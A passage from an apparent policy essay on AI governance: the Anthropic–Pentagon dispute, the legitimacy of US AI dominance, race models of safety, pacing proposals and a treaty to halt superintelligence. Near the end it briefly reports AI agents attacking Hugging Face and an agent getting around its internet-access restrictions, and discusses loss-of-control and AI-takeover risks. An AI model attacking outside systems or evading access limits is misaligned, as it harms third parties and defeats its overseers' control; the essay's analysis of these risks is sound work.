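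Amodei is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and AI that advises on strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, so he suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He wants companies to promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, not to let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control companies this powerful, but he doesn't say who would punish a company that broke its promise.

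He also argues that only AI of comparable power could defend a country against these tools. He means that democracies have to keep up with China, but the same argument applies inside a democracy. Congress, the courts and the press might be unable to detect an abuse in time if the White House had far better AI than they did. A balance of power within the United States would require the government to share its best models with the institutions meant to restrain it.

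### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A few weeks after the essay, Amodei's company, Anthropic, was arguing with the American government over two of these limits. Anthropic had been the first company to put a frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to its court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026), the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without any human involvement.

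On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He didn't permanently rule out autonomous weapons, but considered today's models too unreliable for them. The Pentagon, he wrote, had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that the first threat treats Claude as a danger and the second as indispensable.

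Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces could do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argued that it may not keep control over lawful military uses of technology the armed forces depend on.

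On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the designation affected customers only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

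The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation because the law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). She called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

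On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The law in that case also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. They didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

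The Pentagon's ban therefore still stands. In September, the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably hear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

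The Pentagon and Anthropic still describe their disagreement differently. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, according to *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) on the website Freedom Bunker. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two Anthropic says it kept.

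OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is right, the Pentagon can accept limits much like Anthropic's and may object more to a company that refuses to give up the final say. OpenAI says companies should inform such decisions but not make them alone.

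Both sides have a reasonable claim. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that could veto military operations would be the kind of private power he warns about. But "all lawful uses" would allow the executive to do anything Congress hasn't yet thought to forbid. Congress could resolve both problems by setting the limits in law, which would give them a democratic basis and apply them to every supplier. The Pentagon can easily escape one company's limits as long as it can buy from rivals. If one company were years ahead of its rivals, the Pentagon couldn't easily replace it but would have far more reason to take it over.

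### The rest of the world

American elections do little to protect people who can't vote in them. Donald Trump won in 2024 with about 77 million votes, equal to slightly less than 1% of the world's population. A Kenyan whose messages an American AI reads has no vote in the United States and little chance in its courts. Anthropic's rule on surveillance wouldn't protect that person either, because it covers only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful intelligence work abroad.

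Power over people who didn't choose it can still be legitimate, meaning that its holder has a right to it. Three common grounds for that right are that the people subject to the power consented to it, that they have a fair part in deciding how it is used, and that it serves them well.

An agreement between the United States and China would have the consent of two governments, only one of which is elected. The roughly 190 other countries would have no part in it, although a slower pace of AI could delay medicines they need as well as protect them from accidents. A coalition has a better claim to consent because each government chooses whether to join, but only if it can realistically refuse. David Hume argued in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Today a country that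 refuses American terms can use Chinese models that are about seven months behind. If those models were three years behind, more countries would join, but their consent would mean less because refusing would be harder. Lasting dominance doesn't depend on the consent of anyone outside the United States.

A fair procedure would at least give people a hearing, explain decisions to them and let them appeal. Washington and Beijing could offer this by letting other countries comment on a draft agreement and see the inspectors' results. A coalition whose members vote would do much better, but Amodei's proposal gives members no vote on how companies develop frontier models. Even giving every democracy a vote would leave out most people. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated that 28% of the world's population lived in democracies in 2024. If it had counted India as a democracy, the figure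 would have been about 46%. American dominance would leave these procedures to American voters and courts.

All three outcomes could be defended by their results. An agreement that prevented a disaster would benefit people who had no say in it. A coalition or a dominant United States might cure diseases everywhere, but rich democracies have a mixed record of sharing medicine. They began vaccinating their citizens against COVID-19 in December 2020, and a year later fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that even someone with a kind master isn't free, because the master could change his mind. On his view, no amount of donated medicine would make people in other countries free if they had no way to hold Washington to its promises.

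Many governments outside the two leading countries want more say in these decisions. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of seven major international initiatives on governing AI, while the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, took part in all of them. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for everyone, especially in poorer countries. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned against letting AI become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of billionaires.

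American allies have similar worries. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was working with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres). The next month the UN General Assembly voted by 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can only advise governments.

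People can want a say in how AI is governed and still trust Washington more than Beijing. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. This gives American advocates some support, but also suggests many people would prefer somebody else to write the rules.

### China's cooperation organisation

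China has tried to appeal to countries that feel left out. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, to help countries coordinate their rules and give poorer ones more access to AI. Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Its members include Singapore and Kazakhstan.

Those governments chose to join, so their consent gives the organisation some claim to legitimacy. If every member had an equal vote, its procedure would also be fairer than anything Washington offers. But voting rules can leave a founding country with more control than it appears to have. China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, and can veto its major decisions because they need 75% of the votes and China has about 26%. The United States can similarly block changes to the World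 Bank's charter, which need 85% of the votes, because it holds about 16%.

China's larger problem is that its government asks other countries to trust it with rules for AI while denying its own citizens a free vote or a free press. Its 2023 rules require AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values", so its companies train their models to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen killings. Some foreign users have retrained open-weight models to discuss these subjects, but Chinese users can't vote for different rules. Beijing also insists that countries respect each other's sovereignty. That principle protects small states from interference, but it doesn't protect their citizens from governments that use AI to repress them.

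### If the alternative is worse

Advocates can concede most of this and still have a strong reply, which is that nobody is offering a fair world government, and that if the United States gives up its lead, the Chinese Communist Party may take it. American courts ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and one ruled against the government. A Chinese company that defied the People's Liberation Army could not expect such a hearing. For someone in Taiwan, or a Chinese dissident abroad, that difference could matter more than whether Kenya has a vote.

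The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane offer a way to judge this reply in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They argue that an imperfect institution can be legitimate if it avoids serious injustice, keeps to its stated purposes, and provides benefits that people couldn't otherwise get. It becomes hard to defend once a clearly better alternative could be adopted without undue difficulty or harm.

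By this standard, the United States is justified in refusing to sell China the means to overtake it. It can also protect its models from theft and form a coalition with willing democracies without waiting for every country to agree. But since it is six to eight months ahead, it could avoid Chinese dominance without extending its lead, either by keeping the lead it has or by negotiating limits that leave both countries able to defend themselves. Amodei answers that two equal powers might not stay equal, and that each could still repress its own people. The first point is a reason to keep a margin of safety. The second adds little to the case for a larger lead, because the Party would still govern China either way.

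A Chinese threat doesn't justify weakening the checks on power at home either. If the argument for American leadership is that the US government answers to voters and courts, every exemption from their scrutiny weakens that argument. The threat also gives Washington no reason to deny friendly countries a say when giving them one wouldn't help China.

An American government that claimed a temporary right to lead could accept limits like those the Roman Republic placed on its dictators. In an emergency, a consul gave a dictator exceptional power for a particular task, and the dictator had to step down within six months. The system worked for about three centuries, and then the Romans stopped appointing dictators. When Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, he took it without a time limit. To limit American power over AI, Congress could let emergency powers expire unless it voted to renew them,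 and Washington could state in advance what China would have to do for the controls to be relaxed.

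## Does a lead make AI development safer?

Advocates of a US lead also argue that it would make AI development safer. Dario Amodei made this case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and Amodei hopes it will one day work like a medical scan, showing developers whether a model is deceiving them. He argued that if democracies are clearly ahead as they approach very powerful AI, they can use part of their lead to get interpretability working before they go further. If China has caught up by then, he argued, neither side will dare to slow down. He thought strict chip controls could produce a lead of one or two years, which might decide whether interpretability was ready in time.

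He expected the scan to take five to ten years and thought very powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so even two years would have covered only part of the gap. His smaller goal for 2027 was for Anthropic to reliably detect most problems in its models.

How much time a lead gives developers also depends on how the United States gets it. Suppose America is three years from a dangerous level of AI and China is three and a half. If chip controls delay China by a year, American developers can take up to four and a half years without falling behind. If America instead speeds up and gets there in two years, its researchers would have a powerful model to study for longer, but they would still have only three and a half years in total before China got there too. They would have less if Chinese companies copied the American advances.

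### Whether being first is worth anything

Max Tegmark thinks this kind of planning misses the main danger. In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), he distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He puts the race to AGI in the second category because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and it makes no difference which country builds an AGI that nobody can control. He writes that most alignment work trains models not to say harmful things, which doesn't show what they would do with more power. The most capable systems also combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and research on controlling these combined systems has barely begun.

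Bauschard raises a similar problem for anyone who expects AI to make factories, alliances and minerals irrelevant. He asks why they assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes that powerful.

Amodei and Tegmark agree that losing control of AI would be a disaster, but they disagree about how long it will take to learn how to prevent it. If researchers need 18 months, a 24-month lead is extremely valuable and a seven-month lead may not be enough. If they need 20 years, no lead that anyone has proposed would help. Tegmark would accept a wait of a couple of decades. He could be right about the time needed, since nobody has yet shown how to control a superintelligence, but he could also be too pessimistic, because today's models give researchers much more to study than those of 2024 did.

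One commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI is worse, or more likely, than a permanent dictatorship. Someone who sees a 10% chance of losing control and a 50% chance that a Chinese victory would lead to lasting tyranny will want to race, even if they accept much of what Tegmark says, while someone who reverses those estimates won't.

Tegmark proposes moving ahead quickly with "tool AI", which is controllable AI that helps with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Countries would set safety standards for it in their own interest, as they do for aircraft. Before releasing AGI, a company would have to show that the risk was acceptably low, just as a jet engine's maker must show that the chance of failure is below 0.0001% per hour. The United States could start setting standards without waiting for China, but regulators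 would struggle to decide which systems count as tools, since a model such as Mythos can both repair software and break into it.

### How a margin affects caution

Two groups of researchers have modelled how careful a leader can be without losing the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

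A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know how capable the others are, the leader's level of safety is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the leader's margin in capability over the runner-up.

The leader can't simply choose to be safer, because that would tempt the runner-up to cut corners. Suppose the margin is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could win by lowering its own to just under 0.5, which would give it almost a 50% chance of success. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the runner-up, so the runner-up would cut corners. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.3 to win. Letting the leader win would also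 be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting corners. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster.

| Leader's margin | Risk of disaster if enmity is 0.5 | Risk of disaster if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

In this model a larger margin makes the leader more careful, as Amodei says, but halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the margin. It is the runner-up's enmity that matters, because the runner-up decides whether to cut corners. America's safety would therefore depend partly on how badly Beijing expected to fare if America won. If Washington doubled its margin from 0.3 to 0.6 but also convinced Beijing that an American victory would be twice as bad, the risk would stay at 40%.

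Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams become more dangerous when they know more about each other. With two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. It rises to 67% if everyone knows everything, because a team that can see it is in a close race takes more risks. This is a problem for arms control, because inspectors who confirm that a rival has slowed down may also reveal that it is nearly level. Adding teams generally increases the risk as well. With five teams instead of two, the risk when no team knows any capabilities rises from 50% to 80%.

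The margin in the formula is the lead over the nearest rival, whatever its nationality, and the leading American companies are each other's nearest rivals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race and beating OpenAI while it prepares to go public. If Anthropic is seven months ahead of Alibaba but only a few weeks ahead of OpenAI, its lead over OpenAI limits how careful it can be. The national lead makes companies safer only if they slow down together. Amodei's second step would have them do so, but he wants an antitrust exemption first, according to The New Indian Express.

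### Who would pause in a race between two countries

The KU Leuven preprint mentioned earlier, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), applies similar reasoning to governments. Each of two countries either races to superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, with terrible results for both countries. If it has paused, there is none. The countries end up in one of four situations:

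1. **Safe Harmony.** Both pause.
2. **Trust.** Each will pause if the other does, but will race if the other races.
3. **Preemption.** Both race.
4. **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Which one they end up in depends on four quantities. The capability gap determines the leader's probability P of winning if both countries make the same choice. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything. The cost of losing control, C, measures how bad that would be compared with the value of winning safely, which is 1. The uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. The laggard will join a pause only if

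C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1

where s is 0.85, the chance that racing turns out safely, and B is (1 − s) / σ, the benefit of racing while the rival pauses. The leader's condition is the same with 1 − P in place of P. As the lead grows, P rises, so the leader needs less fear of a disaster to pause and the laggard needs more.

A similar formula gives the point at which a country would pause even if its rival raced. The table combines both formulas, assuming that the winner takes everything and that uncertainty is 0.1.

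| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Losing control costs 2 | Losing control costs 3 | Losing control costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Trust | Trust | Trust |
| 73% | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 88% | Subversion | Subversion | Safe Harmony |

If the harm from losing control is set at 3, a growing lead makes agreement harder. Two equal countries could agree to pause, but a laggard with only a 12% chance of winning would rather race while the leader pauses. If the harm is set at 5, a growing lead helps. The leader no longer worries about being overtaken and pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard is frightened enough to pause too.

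Sharing the benefits can persuade the laggard to pause when a larger lead cannot. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning and the harm from losing control is set at 3, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 changes the outcome from Subversion to Safe Harmony. At that level of harm, widening the lead further would never persuade the laggard to pause. More uncertainty also helps when the countries are evenly matched. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the minimum harm at which both could agree to pause from about 1.6 to 0.8.

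However, the same numbers also support having a large lead. Despite the risk of subversion, a leader that starts with an 88% chance of winning still wins 62% of the time if it pauses. The overall risk of losing control is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both countries race. If the leader starts with a 98% chance, the risk falls to about 1%. A country far enough ahead can make its AI safe while its rival races, which is what Amodei hopes for.

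Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. They assume that both countries consider losing control equally bad, which rules out a cautious US facing a less cautious China, or the reverse. The modeled race also ends when one country wins, whereas in reality the loser could continue and build its own superintelligence, perhaps less carefully. The US would then have to use its lead to protect the world from China's AI as well as its own.

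They believe governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would favour a pause. Their evidence includes the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI safety institutes founded afterwards, and an executive order by Joe Biden. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and The New Indian Express reported that he called fear of AI a "hoax" in September 2026. The accidents of 2026 may have alarmed officials more than the declarations.

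### Whether leaders spend their lead

A lead gives a developer time to be careful, but the developer may not use it. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, took effect. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

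This rule follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, because a company that stops in a close race may only let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company adopted the rule, none would stop when the race was closest. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead, and a company about to sell shares has reasons to conclude that it doesn't have one. Karpf notes that Anthropic has told investors its products could serve a market worth $30 trillion a year.

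Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He believes a leading company can also get its rivals to adopt better practices, which he calls a "race to the top", although he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. He adds that rivals can also copy good practices from a company in second place.

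In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. American companies were six to eight months ahead of China at the time, but their lead hadn't made them careful enough to prevent these incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down afterwards. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August Anthropic said it had stopped its outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would stop all other training of its most capable models and any testing or use of them that involved tools. Reuters, citing The Wall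 Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model it planned to release in October.

These pauses show that companies will give up some time after something goes badly wrong. Two weeks is about one-fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and no public measurement shows that China gained on them as a result. But OpenAI didn't have a clear lead over Anthropic when it paused, so fear of another accident seems to explain its decision better than a comfortable lead does. The lead over China may have made the pauses easier to accept, but neither company appears to have waited for that lead to be large enough before pausing.

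When a company promises to slow down, someone also needs to check that it does. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully done so, partly to protect its trade secrets.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei explains why he now wants to slow AI development, which he opposed doing in 2023. He argues that models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any serious degree, so studying them for clues to dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Companies would spend the time on interpretability, alignment, testing and what he calls "operational excellence", according to The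 Indian Express.

He also says that coordinated pacing needn't make the United States lose its lead, but this is hard to reconcile with his request for a delay of a year or two. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that democracies acting alone can slow down only as far as their lead allows. That delay would use up the whole 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028, and the swarm of agents he fears could come well before then.

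He proposes widening the lead with the controls described earlier. In May 2026 Anthropic described America's task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". Slowing down for safety deliberately uses up that advantage, and makes sense only if the safety work gets done.

China might also slow down without meaning to if the United States did, because it learns so much from American companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, puts the American lead at four to eight months. But it estimates that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up, because China would have no new American models to distil or methods to copy.

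Suppose America and China now progress at the same speed, America leads by L months, and a share f of China's progress comes from following America. If America stopped, China would continue at 1 − f of its present speed and catch up after L / (1 − f) months. With a six-month lead and half of China's progress coming from America, that would take 12 months. If America instead halved its speed, China would slow to three-quarters of its present speed and catch up in two years. America would make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so in both cases it would have a year more than at full speed.

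The estimate is uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, suggests that an American pause might gain only about six months. Chinese companies could also keep learning from models that were already public, so they might catch up quickly at first and slow down later. But the independent estimate quoted earlier, that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American advances, supports the higher figure.

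Slowing down could even leave America further ahead in the end. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies' security isn't good enough to keep out a determined government. If they raced to superhuman AI now, China might steal it almost immediately, whereas improving their security first would delay them but might let them keep what they built.

The group suggests several ways for the US government to slow its own companies:

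- **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all of their compute to serve customers and none to improve their models.
- **Fixed shares of compute.** At least 70%, for example, would go to serving customers and 25% to safety research that companies publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable.
- **Older research assistants.** Companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
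- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a set level.

The group prefers the last option in principle because it rewards companies for being safer as well as slower. But it relies most on the assessors' judgment, so a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Companies could also dispute those judgments far more easily than a count of their chips.

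The timing of a slowdown matters as much as the method. The AI Futures Project would save most of the delay for after AI has taken over programming, when progress will be fastest and the models will be most useful for safety research. Its members' median forecasts for when AI takes over programming range from 2027 to 2030. A government that uses up its lead in 2027 may not have one in 2029. But if it waits for the perfect moment, it may not recognize that moment, and it will have had no practice at slowing AI development.

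Even a well-used lead might not be enough to make AI development safe. As an illustration, the group supposes that a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of AI permanently taking power from people, and that American regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about these numbers, but someone can strongly support using the lead and still expect an appalling risk to remain.

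For that reason, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would have the United States stop AI research first, as a sign to China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Lifland, who belongs to the same group, believes that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

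Amodei wants AI development to continue under speed limits set by Congress in law. He rejects a pause partly because he is unwilling to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But Lifland's plan also has the US resume development before China overtakes it, so their deeper disagreement is about how soon anyone can make superintelligence safe. Amodei says that with the right choices the risks can become "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong.

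### What safety rules would cost the lead

Opponents of regulation often say that safety rules would let China win. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to calculate how much such rules would hurt the US in the race in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (late 2025). He looked mainly at bills in California and New York, which would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

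He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million a year on similar work. OpenAI's next big model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add 0.1% or less to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delays and paperwork would matter more, and suggested a total of 1%. He added another 1% for rules that might come next, such as outside audits. That 2% would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8 times.

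That would shorten the lead by about three days, by the formula given earlier and with effective compute growing thirteenfold a year. Even if Alexander were wrong by a factor of ten and the rules added 20% to costs, the lead would shrink by less than a month. Selling chips to China could shorten it far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress that generous exports would have cut America's advantage over China in new compute for 2026 from tenfold or more to about twofold. A drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by seven and a half months. That drop hasn't happened, because China has bought few of the chips on offer.

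Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. California's law requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would help governments catch smugglers and monitor a treaty. Alexander also argues that modest rules now could prevent an accident that would provoke much harsher regulation.

But his figures cover only disclosure and testing, and a real slowdown could shrink the lead much more. If a rule left American companies with a tenth of the compute they now use for research, the same formula implies a loss of nearly 11 months, which is more than the entire lead today. The loss would be smaller if China also slowed down because it had less to copy. A government can therefore require tests and audits without worrying about China, but it can't slow its companies drastically for long without an agreement or a much larger lead.

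### A treaty that gives up the lead

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would give up the lead. They think a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that nobody is on course to make superintelligence safe in time. They say learning how to make it safe could take decades, and they propose a treaty that would stop governments and companies from building it until researchers have done so.

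The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on the council that runs it. The main limit would apply to the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations:

- Members would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring.
- Anyone could train smaller models freely.

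These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum. The treaty would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips. People could keep using today's models where they were safe.

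A limit on training compute alone would soon fail. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency each year, a model trained at the limit in three years would be as capable as one trained with 27 times as much compute today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Inspectors would find it much harder to check what a few mathematicians are working on than to count chips, and some of that research would look like ordinary science.

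Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. It would delay useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, and might expose secrets to inspectors. It would create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present race does. The United States would also give up its lead. American companies might keep better models for a while, since China couldn't legally train anything as large, but they couldn't use their advantage in chips to pull further ahead.

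This removes Beijing's main objection to Amodei's plan, which asks China to accept limits while chip controls remain in place, but it also removes the protection against cheating that a lead gives Washington. If China hid a large data centre, the United States would have to find it and respond before China passed the frozen American models. Scher and colleagues would use intelligence agencies, supply-chain records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers to look for hidden chips. They warn that a treaty limited to the two countries would probably last only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, so the coalition would have to bring in or restrain nearly everyone else. They concede that the political will for any of this doesn't yet exist.
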